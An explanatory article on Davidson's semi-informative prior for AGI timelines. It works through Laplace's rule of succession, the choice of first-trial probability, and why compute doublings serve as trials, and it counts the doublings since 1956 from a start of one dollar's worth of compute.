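# Compute doublings as trials: a prior over when AGI arrives

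## What is a semi-informative prior over AGI timelines?

A semi-informative prior over AGI timelines is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before looking at a particular body of evidence. Here the forecaster bases those probabilities on the effort that has gone into the field, the record of comparable projects in science and technology, and the fact that AGI has not arrived. The forecaster sets aside nearly everything people know about AI itself, such as what current systems can do, how they work, and what their builders expect.

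Tom Davidson developed the method for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). Throughout, Davidson asks how likely AGI is by the end of 2036. He chose that date because Holden Karnofsky, the organisation's chief executive, had in 2016 put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years above 10%, and Davidson wanted a figure that readers could compare with Karnofsky's.

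Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A collection of narrow programs would count if together they covered the whole range of tasks, but a system that cost a thousand times a human wage would not, however capable it was. Other writers use the term differently, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Davidson's definition is based on ability and price, so AGI could arrive under it well before employers had replaced anybody.

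Compute is the amount of computation that a piece of work uses. Its unit here is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP is a quantity, like a litre, and not a speed. (Hardware makers quote speeds in FLOP per second.)

### A forecaster in isolation

Davidson frames the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose someone went into isolation in 1956, the year of the workshop at Dartmouth College that most people take as the start of AI as a field. Each year they learn the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers and the amount of compute used, and whether anyone has built AGI. By 2021, no one has. What probability should they assign to AGI arriving by some later year?

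The isolated forecaster still has common sense and a general education. Davidson assumes this person knows that a serious academic field has explicitly aimed at AGI since 1956, that science and engineering have produced many powerful technologies over the last few centuries, that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and that it would probably have a massive effect on society. The forecaster can also use intuitions about what a reasonable forecast looks like. For instance, it would be odd to think AGI ten times as likely to arrive in the 2050s as in the 2060s without a specific reason.

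The forecaster may not use anything about the achievements or methods of AI research. This rules out extrapolating from benchmark scores, estimating what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come, comparing AI systems with the brain, and consulting AI researchers about their own timelines. It even rules out the modest thought, available to anyone in 2021, that the best systems were too far from AGI to get there by 2023. (The compute version of the prior bends these rules in places, since some of its inputs come from estimates about the brain.)

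Davidson leaves out so much evidence in order to get a starting point, while granting that for some people the excluded evidence is the most important there is. Someone who arrives at 5% this way can then ask whether the rest of the evidence should raise or lower that probability. Sarma and colleagues see similar value in the method, because detailed models of AI progress may all share the same mistakes and base rates from the wider history of technology offer an outside check. But the prior doesn't account for the size of the gap between current systems and AGI, so its near-term probabilities will be too high when the gap is plainly wide, as Davidson concedes, and too low when it is plainly narrow.

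### Laplace's rule of succession

The classic tool for this kind of ignorance comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The share of past days with a sunrise is a poor estimate, because it is 100% whether the record covers three days or three million. The same calculation for AGI, which has not arrived in any past year, gives 0% forever, which is also a poor estimate.

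Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability p of success. Knowing nothing about p, he spread his belief evenly over all the values from 0 to 1, so that p was as likely to lie between 0.50 and 0.51 as between 0.90 and 0.91. Each sunrise then shifts belief towards higher values of p, by Bayes' theorem, and the average of p over the updated distribution is the probability that the next trial succeeds. After s successes in n trials, that average works out at

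(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the rule of succession. It equals the share of all days that had a sunrise, if the observer starts with two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without, and then adds the real ones.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the full derivation and Laplace's own figure. Laplace believed the Earth was 5,000 years old, which made 1,826,213 sunrises, so he put the chance that the sun would not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. He added that this held only for someone who knew nothing else about why the sun rises, a caveat many of his critics ignored. One objected that by the same reasoning a ten-year-old child has a probability of 11/12 of living another year, and an eighty-year-old man a probability of 81/82. Those figures are absurd only because the rule leaves out what everyone knows about ageing.

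### Sixty-four failed years

Every AGI trial so far has failed, so s is 0 and the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each calendar year since 1956 counts as a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the probability of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2021, the probability for 2022 is 1/67, and it keeps falling with each further failure.

To get the probability by 2036, multiply the chances that each of the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fails:

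65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81.

Every numerator cancels the denominator before it, and what survives is about 80%. So Laplace's rule gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2036.

For the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956, before any failures, Laplace's rule would have given a 1/2 chance of success in the first year and a 10/11 chance, or 91%, within the first ten. But anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. Laplace's caveat applies here, since we do know something else about the process. The early optimism also still raises the estimate decades later. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has failed to arrive in previous years. A forecaster who also began with some doubt would end up with a lower probability in 2021.

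The rule's second fault is that its early forecasts depend on the length chosen for each trial. With trials of two years instead of one, the probability of AGI in the first decade drops to 83%, and with trials of one month it rises to 99%, because the first trial gets a 50% chance however long it is. The forecast for 2036 stays within half a percentage point of 20% for all three trial lengths, because by 2021 the failures outweigh the starting assumption. This stability does not make the starting assumption defensible.

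### The four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's machinery and turns the choices hidden inside it into inputs. There are four.

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial produces AGI. Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes determines how fast failures lower the estimated chance per trial. Laplace's rule has one.
- The start of the count is the moment from which failures become informative. For AI the natural choice is 1956.
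- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt: a year, a certain amount of research, a certain increase in compute.

The prior is "semi-informative" because the forecaster chooses these inputs using common sense and the record of similar projects. It uses more information than an uninformative prior like Laplace's, but far less than an informed one.

Underneath, the change is small. Laplace's even spread over p belongs to a family of curves known as beta distributions, and Davidson allows any member of the family. Two numbers pick out the curve, the virtual successes and the virtual failures, and the first-trial probability is the share of successes among the two together. With one virtual success and one virtual failure the curve is flat, which is Laplace's case. With one virtual success and 299 virtual failures, most of the weight sits on very small values of p and the first-trial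 probability is 1/300. Each real failure adds one to the count of failures and leaves a curve of the same family, so the arithmetic stays easy. The whole update fits in one line:

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v).

Here p is the unknown chance of success per trial, which is constant in the model (a simplification, as Davidson admits). E(p) is the average of p over all the values the forecaster still thinks possible, and it is also the probability that the next trial succeeds. N is the inverse of the first-trial probability, so a probability of 1/300 means N = 300. The number of failed trials is n, and the number of virtual successes is v. Before any failures, n is 0 and E(p) is 1/N. After a very large number of failures, N hardly matters and E(p) approaches v/n.

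Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a plain-language guide to the report, illustrates the role of v, the number of virtual successes, with an example in which the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first 100 trials fail. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/200; with ten, it falls only to 1/110. Davidson also considers 0.1 virtual successes, which would lower it to 1/1,100. He thinks that drop is far too large, because 100 straight failures are not very surprising when the chance of success is about 1/100 each time; the probability of such a run is 37%. He thinks ten virtual successes make the estimate respond too little to failures, which would be appropriate only if there were many close precedents. He favours values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

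That choice has a practical advantage. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials has a simple form, by the same cancelling of fractions as before:

k / ((N − 1) + n + k).

N − 1 is the forecaster's initial median estimate of how many trials success would take, because the probability of success within the first N − 1 trials is exactly one half. So the forecast depends on that initial estimate, the number of trials that have failed, and the number still to come.

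The formula also shows how to avoid the slicing problem. Suppose a forecaster judges that a field like AI had a 10% chance of success in its first twenty years. This implies a median of 180 trials if trials are yearly, or 2,160 if they are monthly. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 16/(180 + 64 + 16) with yearly trials and 192/(2,160 + 768 + 192) with monthly trials, both of which equal 6.2%. The results match because the forecaster fixes the probability of success over a period of real effort and derives the first-trial probability from it. Laplace's rule instead fixes the first-trial probability, so the probability over the same period depends on how many trials it is divided into.

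### The calendar-year prior

The remaining input, the first-trial probability, matters most. To choose it, Davidson treats each calendar year as one trial and looks at four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that AGI might resemble.

The reference class he finds most relevant is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven examples, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median would give a first-trial probability of 1/76. But the list leaves out fields that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the technologies on it, so his conservative reading is a 25% chance within a hundred years of effort, or a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimistic reading gives 1/50, and he thinks anything under 1/3,000 is too dismissive of a field with substantial resources.

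Two other classes set upper limits on the first-trial probability. In 2020, scientific fields were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies. If each had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect implausibly many of them within a decade, which suggests a limit of 1/100. Technologies that transformed work and society as deeply as AGI might have also been rare. Assuming there have been two, and allowing for the faster pace of modern progress, Davidson gets a limit of 1/130. The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of roughly 1 in 170 per year of research. This class has the best data of the four, but he gives it the least weight because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

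From these arguments, Davidson settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with 1/300 as the central figure. (Epoch AI's guide mistakenly gives this probability as 4%, which is about what the calendar-year prior yields for 2036.) He calls each argument fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Hindsight is another concern. Anyone choosing the number in 2021 knew that AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI. If that knowledge lowered their choice, the calculation counts the same failures twice.

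With 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956, the yearly chance falls from 1/300 to 1/364 over the 64 failed years. The probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is

16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%.

The table compares this with other first-trial probabilities. The middle column gives the chance of success in the first sixteen years of the count, before any failures. The last column gives the chance of success from 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures.

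| First-trial probability | First 16 years, seen from 1956 | 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

In this model, the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed to build it for so long has real force only against someone who began as an optimist. For someone who started at 1/1,000, sixty-four years of failure are about what one would expect and barely change the estimate. To reach a probability as low as 1% or 2% by 2036, one must have believed before the field began that AGI would probably take many centuries.

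The remaining inputs matter less. Halving the virtual successes to 0.5 lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%, and increasing them to ten raises it to 5.1%. Starting the count in 2000, around when computers of roughly the brain's power first became affordable to the largest buyers, gives 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate work, gives 0.22% if every ancient year counts as much as a modern one. Such equal weighting is hard to justify. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the period before 1956 adds only about 139 trials and the estimate is 3.1%.

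The model also implies that AGI will eventually arrive if the trials continue long enough. Davidson tests the effect of starting with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible. The failures to date raise that belief to 23%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%.

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, though, because it gives 1957, when the field was tiny, the same weight as 2020, when thousands of researchers had enormous computers. So Davidson also ran the calculation with two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years (years of work by one person) so far. The other is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop a single AI system. His central estimate for 2036 rises to 8% with the first definition and to about 15% with the second. Under the second definition, one doubling of compute is about seventy trials.

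## Why count doublings instead of equal amounts of compute?

In the compute prior, a trial is a 1% rise in "the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system to date". This amount is a record, so it can only go up. Davidson assumes that every 1% rise has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

One doubling is about seventy of these 1% trials, since seventy successive rises of 1% multiply the record by 2.007. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that held the record when Davidson wrote, took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The next 1% trial would have taken a training run about 3 × 10^21 FLOP larger, and the next doubling a run of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

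### Why the size of a step does not matter

The size of a trial did matter under Laplace's rule. The chance of AGI in the first decade was 83% if a trial lasted two years, 91% if it lasted one year, and 99% if it lasted one month. The distortion would be just as bad with compute. For a thousandfold rise in the record, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance of AGI if a trial is a tenfold increase, 91% if it is a doubling, and 99.9% if it is a 1% increase.

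The cure is the same as for calendar years: fix the chance of success over a substantial stretch of effort, and derive the first-trial probability from it. For compute, write M for the median number of doublings that the forecaster expected at the outset, F for the doublings that have failed so far, and D for the doublings still to come by the forecast date. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI by that date is

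D / (M + F + D).

This is the formula from the previous section with doublings as the trials. Switching to 1% increases multiplies M, F and D by about seventy, and that factor cancels. With invented values of 100 for M, 50 for F and 10 for D, the chance is 10/160 in doublings and 700/11,200 in 1% increases, which are both 6.25%. The forecast is the same even though the first-trial probability falls from 1/101 to 1/7,001.

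With other numbers of virtual successes, large steps cause small discrepancies in the forecast. Davidson finds that the forecast for 2036 still agrees to two significant figures if more than five trials have already failed and more than five are still to come. He uses steps of about 0.01% in his own calculations, because smaller steps don't change the result. In the limit of infinitely small steps, only the ratio between two levels of compute matters, so going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP counts exactly as much as going from 10^23 to 10^24.

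A change of trial is harmless in this way if it keeps the ratio between the numbers of trials in any two periods the same. Davidson calls such a change trivial. Changing from years to months is trivial, since the 1960s and the 1990s have equal numbers of trials either way. Changing from years to doublings is not, because the record may double five times in one decade and fifteen times in another. Changing from doublings to equal amounts of compute is not trivial either, so we need an argument for choosing one over the other.

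### Equal percentages or equal amounts

Suppose a trial were a fixed amount of compute, say 10^20 FLOP, added to the record. The table shows a record that starts at 10^20 FLOP and doubles ten times.

| Rise in the record, in units | Trials if each unit is a trial | Trials if each doubling is a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 to 512 | 504 | 6 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 512 | 1 |
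| All ten doublings | 1,023 | 10 |

If each equal amount of compute counted as one trial, the last doubling would contain more trials than all of history before it. A system that used ten times as much compute as the previous record holder would account for 90% of all the trials ever made. A forecaster could therefore learn almost nothing from the decades of earlier failures.

Counting equal amounts of compute has the unwelcome effect of concentrating the forecast around the median. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI needs no more than C units of compute is C/(M + C), where M is now the median in units. That chance is 1/11 at a tenth of the median and 10/11 at ten times the median, so 82% of the probability lies within a factor of ten of the median. Davidson makes the more general point that equal amounts put almost all of the probability into one or two orders of magnitude (factors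 of ten) of effort.

He uses percentages mainly because nobody starting out in 1956 could have been so sure about the order of magnitude. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure now. Two biological yardsticks from elsewhere in his report, the computation in a human brain over thirty years and the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution, come to about 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP. A forecaster who takes both seriously needs a distribution that covers at least seventeen orders of magnitude, and counting doublings provides one. With a median of 100 doublings, the hundredfold range around the median holds 1.7% of the probability, compared with 82% when counting equal amounts of compute. The rest is spread widely on both sides.

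Counting equal amounts also concentrates the probability in a short span of time when inputs grow exponentially. Davidson puts that span at about twenty years. For compute it could be much shorter, since a record that doubled every year would grow a hundredfold in under seven years.

Counting equal amounts of compute gives even stranger forecasts later on, if the record again doubles every year. When the record is about a thousandth of the median, the chance of AGI in the coming year is 0.1%. Ten years later, with the record at the median, the chance is 33%. It then rises towards 50% and stays there, because each year brings as many new trials as all the previous years together. After another century of failure, the forecaster would still give even odds for the next year. Davidson finds the same pattern when he treats each researcher-year as a trial and lets the number of researchers grow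 exponentially. Even a thousand or a million years of failure would not lower the forecaster's confidence in the year ahead, which he considers unreasonable and gives as one reason for rejecting this definition of a trial. If each doubling is a trial and the median is 100 doublings, the yearly chance instead starts at 1/101 and falls to 1/201 after a hundred years of failure.

The calendar-year prior would give exactly that second pattern. When the record grows at a steady percentage rate, every year contains the same number of compute trials, so the two priors have the same shape. Their shapes differ only when that rate rises or falls.

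Percentages also allow for diminishing returns, which seem to be common in research. An extra 10^20 FLOP doubles a record of 10^20 but raises a record of 10^24 by only 0.01%. Counting equal amounts of compute would give it the same weight in both cases. However, percentages leave out the value of time. Ten doublings count as ten trials whether they take two years or thirty, although researchers may well need time to learn from each generation of systems before they can make good use of the next. Davidson acknowledges this omission for the researcher-year version, and it seems at least as serious for compute, which can grow much faster than a workforce.

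### The research model behind the doublings

Davidson also connects the definition to a standard piece of economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described technological progress with an equation in which the number of researchers drives the rate of advance. Davidson puts growth in the compute record in the researchers' place:

dA/dt = δ (dC/dt) A^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology and C is the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system to date. Their rates of increase are dA/dt and dC/dt, and δ is a positive constant that converts growth in compute into growth in technology. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 0, a given addition to C always adds the same amount to A. If φ is positive, earlier advances make later ones easier, as when researchers use old tools to build new ones. If φ is negative, progress gets harder as the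 easy ideas run out.

The equation is an assumption, and Davidson calls it a toy model. It treats growth in the record as the only cause of progress, so A stays constant whenever C does.

**φ is less than 1.** This step is empirical. Dividing Jones's original equation by A shows that the growth rate of technology equals δ times the number of researchers times A^(φ−1). If φ were 1, the last factor would equal 1, and doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. But during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant percentage rate. In this model, the last factor must therefore have shrunk as A rose, which requires φ to be less than 1. Jones drew that conclusion, and Davidson also cites later work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. But all of this evidence is about human researchers across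 many fields, and Davidson applies the result to compute without separate evidence that it holds there.

**A is a power of C.** This step is calculus. Collecting the A terms on one side gives A^(−φ) dA = δ dC. Adding up both sides from zero gives

A^(1−φ) / (1 − φ) = δC,

and solving for A gives

A = kC^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ),

where k is a positive constant made up of δ and φ. (Adding up from zero takes for granted that technology was already growing steadily when the count began, which is a common simplification in growth economics.) Doubling C therefore multiplies A by 2^m, however large C already is. If φ is 0, then m is 1 and A doubles too. If φ is 1/2, then m is 2 and A quadruples. If φ is −1, then m is 1/2 and A rises by 41%.

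If φ were exactly 1, equal amounts of compute would each raise A by the same percentage, so equal amounts, rather than doublings, would be the natural trials. Davidson sees no evidence that φ is exactly 1, and even a slight departure from 1 would make the percentage increases unequal. If φ were above 1, A would become infinite at a finite amount of compute.

**Every 1% gain in A has the same chance of producing AGI.** The argument depends mostly on this assumption, for which Davidson gives two reasons. The first, again, is that his uncertainty about how much progress AGI requires covers many orders of magnitude. The second is that successive 1% gains in technology seem to bring similar amounts of qualitative progress. If equal absolute gains in A had the same chance instead, each successive 1% gain would be more likely than the last to produce AGI. Davidson's impression is that striking breakthroughs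 do not become more frequent in this way. He adds that this alternative would fit equal-amount trials, though strictly it does so only if φ is 0, which makes A proportional to C.

This assumption seems very hard to test, because A has no agreed unit. The logarithm of A could serve equally well as a measure of "the level of technology", and a constant chance per 1% gain in that logarithm would be a different claim.

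A doubling of C always raises A by the same percentage, and that rise contains the same number of 1% gains (about 70 times m). Each gain has the same chance of success, so the chance of success is also the same for every doubling. The forecaster does not need to know φ or δ. They affect how much one doubling raises A, but the forecaster sets the chance per doubling separately, through the first-trial probability. Two people who disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find can therefore use the same prior, provided they both think φ is below 1.

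This derivation mostly replaces an assumption about compute with one about technology, which is perhaps a little easier to judge. It therefore does little to show that the chance per doubling is constant.

### Why the record stands in for all AI compute

The closest match to total researcher-years would be all the compute that AI researchers have ever used. Davidson says he would probably prefer that measure in an ideal world. But it is harder to measure and forecast than the size of the largest system to date, so he uses that size as a proxy.

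The proxy works as long as the record and the total grow at the same rate. If the largest system always accounts for a tenth of all the compute used so far, the two double together and give the same number of trials. If that share fell from a tenth to a fortieth, because developers were putting more of their compute into experiments and smaller systems, the total would double two more times than the record did, and the prior would leave out two trials. If developers instead concentrated their compute on one system, the prior would include too many trials.

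Davidson's second reason for using the record is that it expresses a specific hypothesis, that making the largest systems larger drives progress towards AGI. He thinks this hypothesis is worth exploring in its own right. As evidence that compute matters, he cites Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* and OpenAI's research on scaling laws, which describe how the performance of language models improves with size, data and compute. Epoch AI also lists the importance of training compute as an implicit assumption of these trials. Someone isolated since 1956 would not have known how important compute is, so Davidson treats this as an extra fact the forecaster is allowed to learn. The compute prior is therefore somewhat more informed than the calendar-year prior.

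In an earlier draft, he counted each 1% fall in the price of compute as one trial. He dropped this approach because it misses changes in spending. If the price of compute halves while the budget for the largest system quadruples, the record rises eightfold, which is three doublings. The fall in price accounts for only one of them.

Because only a new record counts, much AI research produces no trials. A thousand systems trained with 99% of the record compute add nothing, and neither does a better algorithm that runs on the same budget. The model gives AGI no chance of arriving in a year without a new record. A system that beats the record by 10% adds about ten of the 1% trials, or a seventh of a doubling. One that uses ten times the record compute adds 3.3 doublings, even though nobody has trained a system with any of the amounts in between.

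In the researcher-year version, trials continue even if the workforce stays the same size, because researcher-years still accumulate, although each further 1% takes longer than the one before. With compute, the trials end if the record stops rising. AGI might then never arrive, even if it is possible and researchers keep working on it.

Counting percentage increases also requires a starting point above zero. Going from no compute to any positive amount is an infinite percentage increase, so a count that began at zero would include infinitely many trials by the time the first system had run. Davidson therefore assumes that the small amount of compute $1 bought in 1956 could not have produced AGI, and counts only the increases above it.

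## Where does the count start, and how many doublings have there been since 1956?

The number of doublings between two levels of compute is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. If C₀ is the starting compute and C₁ is the record today, the number of failed doublings is

F = log₂(C₁ / C₀).

Dividing C₀ by ten raises F by 3.3, however small C₀ already is. The count must start above zero because, as C₀ approaches zero, F grows without limit and the forecast D/(M + F + D) approaches zero.

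Davidson starts the count at the compute that $1 bought in 1956, so the first 1% trial is an increase in spending from $1 to $1.01. He calls the choice of $1 arbitrary.

### Rebuilding the count

Davidson lists the inputs to the count, and the total below is calculated from them. He takes GPT-3 as the record in 2020. Its training run used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. He also assumes that a dollar bought 10^11 times as many FLOP in 2020 as in 1956. The price data come from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague who was estimating how much compute it might take to train a transformative AI system.

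Dividing GPT-3's compute by its cost gives 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar in 2020. The 1956 figure is eleven orders of magnitude lower, at 6.5 × 10^5 FLOP per dollar, so the starting compute is about 650,000 operations. A person doing one multiplication per second, day and night, would finish in about a week.

| | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the largest run | Compute of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
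| 1956 (assumed start) | 6.5 × 10^5 | $1 | 6.5 × 10^5 FLOP |
| 2020 (GPT-3) | 6.5 × 10^16 | $4.6 million | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Rise in orders of magnitude | 11 | 6.7 | 17.7 |
| Rise in doublings | 37 | 22 | 59 |

About 37 of the 59 doublings came from cheaper compute and 22 from higher spending. The total averages 0.92 doublings a year over 64 years, or one every thirteen months.

GPT-3's compute doesn't affect this total. The ratio of the last run to the first is the fall in price times the rise in spending, or 10^11 × 4.6 × 10^6, and neither factor depends on GPT-3's FLOP. If GPT-3's true compute were twice as high, the starting compute would double too and the count would stay at 59. An error in GPT-3's cost would change the count only slightly, since a cost of $9.2 million would add one doubling.

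The fall in the price of compute matters more, and Davidson gives two figures for it. In a footnote, he says the price has fallen by 13.5 orders of magnitude since 1956, which would put the starting compute at about 2,000 FLOP and the count at 67 doublings. But he lists 11 orders of magnitude among the assumptions of his calculation, and the formula also comes closer to his published forecasts with that figure.

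### A check against real systems

The $1 start is a bookkeeping convention, not an estimate of what the leading AI system of 1956 cost to run. We can still check whether the count roughly matches the number of times the actual record has doubled.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted trend lines to the estimates. Their pre-2010 line starts at about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 and doubles every 21 months, which would take it to about 1.4 × 10^5 FLOP by 1956. A separate line, for systems that set a new compute record, starts at about 10^5 FLOP in the 1950s. The starting compute of 6.5 × 10^5 FLOP is five or six times these figures, or two or three doublings higher. Counting from either line to GPT-3 gives about 61 doublings.

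That is very close to 59, considering how different the two methods are. It also suggests that 67 is too many. The trend lines are evidence of how many times the record has doubled since 1956, though they can't be used to determine what a dollar bought that year.

The trend line for record-setting systems before 2009 rests on only ten systems, though, and Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to records because outliers tend to dominate. Their data also cover only systems that learn, and only the compute used in the final training run. They therefore omit early programs that played games or proved theorems by fixed rules. If any of these used more compute than every learning system of its day, the true starting level was higher and there have been fewer doublings. A tenfold error in the 1950s figure would change the count by 3.3 doublings.

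The measurements also show that the average of 0.92 doublings a year doesn't describe any actual period well. The line for record-setting systems reaches about 3 × 10^14 FLOP in 2009, some 30 doublings below GPT-3, so roughly half of all the doublings since the 1950s happened in the last eleven years of the count. The record doubled about 0.6 times a year before 2009 and about 2.7 times a year after.

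Higher spending probably explains most of the change. Under the fall in prices that Davidson assumes, the compute a dollar buys doubled every 21 months on average, about as fast as training compute grew before 2010, so budgets would have grown little over those decades. According to Davidson, spending on the largest training runs then rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, which would account for at least ten of the 22 doublings from spending.

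Even the recent growth was uneven. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. On those figures, the record for training compute rose by little more than half a doubling in three years.

### Starting at $10 or $100

The $1 starting point is arbitrary. Starting at $10 in 1956 instead would remove 3.3 of the failed doublings and leave about 55, while starting at $100 would remove 6.6 and leave 52. Davidson says these changes would raise his compute-based forecasts for 2036 by only about one and two percentage points, respectively.

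The effect is small because the failed doublings are only one part of the formula's denominator, M + F + D, and subtracting three or six from a sum of a hundred or more barely changes the result. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 more doublings will happen by the forecast date. For someone who initially expected a median of 20 doublings, the chance of AGI is 20.3% with a $1 start, 21.0% with $10 and 21.7% with $100. For someone who expected a median of 100, the chances are 11.2%, 11.4% and 11.6%. Davidson's figure of one or two percentage points therefore seems to describe the more sensitive cases.

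These examples hold M fixed. A forecaster could instead fix the level of compute at which AGI becomes an even bet, such as 10^24 FLOP, and derive M by counting the doublings up to it. A higher starting amount then lowers M and F equally, and the forecast moves about twice as far as when M is fixed. This is still a small change for a tenfold difference in the starting amount.

The forecaster would have to start at about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to halve the count. That much compute would have cost nearly $700 million at Davidson's 1956 price, far more than any plausible estimate of the first budget.

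An earlier start would not make much difference either, because it would add few trials. Davidson also finds very early starts less plausible for compute than for calendar years, since there were no digital computers or AI researchers before 1940.

### The late start

The count falls sharply if the forecaster raises the starting compute by fifteen orders of magnitude. Davidson offers an argument for doing so, which he calls the brain debugging hypothesis. Its premises are that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computation per second as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to fix its bugs and check that it works. If both are true, no system developed with less than two weeks' worth of brain computation could have been AGI.

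For the brain, Davidson relies on a report by another colleague, Joe Carlsmith, whose median estimate is that 10^15 FLOP per second would match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. Two weeks contain about 1.2 million seconds, which Davidson rounds to 10^6. The threshold is therefore

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^6 seconds = 10^21 FLOP.

GPT-3 used about 300 times that amount, which is roughly 8.2 doublings. If the count starts late, only about 8 doublings had failed by 2020, and the 50 or so earlier ones are not counted.

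The reason for dropping them is Bayesian. A failed trial normally lowers the forecaster's estimate of p, the chance of success per trial, because failure is more likely if p is small than if p is large. But a training run too small to produce AGI would have failed whatever the value of p, so the forecaster learns nothing about p from its failure. By this argument, AI's long record of failure before compute reached the threshold is no evidence of how hard AGI is to achieve above it.

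Compute also reached the threshold quite recently. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, record-setting systems were still at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP at the end of the trend that ran up to 2016. A new group of much larger systems appeared in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go-playing program, and their trend line starts above 10^21 FLOP. So the late start for compute falls in about 2015 or 2016, and all 8 failed doublings took place within about five years.

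This start is much later than the late start for calendar years, which is 2000, when a machine capable of 10^15 FLOP per second first cost roughly $1 billion. A very rich buyer could have used such a machine to reach the threshold of 10^21 FLOP in under two weeks. Apparently no one did so for another fifteen years, and the compute prior counts only what developers actually used. By 2020, 10^21 FLOP cost about $15,000 at the price implied by GPT-3.

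The threshold's weakest premise is probably that AGI needs as much computation as a brain. Engineers might find a design that needs less, in which case some of the runs below 10^21 FLOP were real attempts and their failure should count. Davidson takes this possibility seriously elsewhere. His other biological starting point, the computation a brain does over thirty years of life, fits the idea that AGI might run on much less compute than a brain, or much more. He doesn't combine that starting point with the late start, partly because the assumptions behind them contradict each other.

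Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is also uncertain. If it were 10^13 FLOP per second, the threshold would be 10^19 FLOP and about 15 doublings would have failed by 2020. At 10^17 FLOP per second, fewer than two would have failed, and at 10^18, GPT-3 would have been too small to count as an attempt. The two weeks are also a guess, but they matter less because doubling the period removes only one doubling. All these variants leave the count far below 59, so a late start, if it is right, doesn't depend much on Carlsmith's exact figure.

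Davidson's definition of AGI allows a collection of narrow programs to qualify. Developers could in principle build such a collection from many systems that each fall below the threshold but together exceed it. Measuring only the largest system would then understate the effort that went into the whole collection.

Another difficulty is that the model's chance of AGI jumps from zero. A training run just below 10^21 FLOP has no chance of producing AGI, but every 1% increase in compute from there has the same chance. Davidson admits a similar fault when he considers starting the calendar-year count in 1966, to allow for a decade in which success was impossible. He says the chance would really rise gradually from zero.

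The argument seems strongest for the smallest runs. Even without a theory of the brain, it's very hard to believe that 10^6 or 10^10 FLOP could have produced a program that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. It is much less obvious that 10^20 FLOP was too little. Someone who dismisses all runs before 2009 but is unsure about later ones could start at 3 × 10^14 FLOP and count about 30 failed doublings, halfway between Davidson's two versions.

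But even this modest claim depends on an estimate of how much computation AGI needs, which the isolated forecaster isn't supposed to use. Davidson grants that the biological hypotheses depart somewhat from the spirit of his project, and says he doesn't literally believe any of them. He includes them because their results are broadly similar to those of his other method, which makes the findings look more robust.

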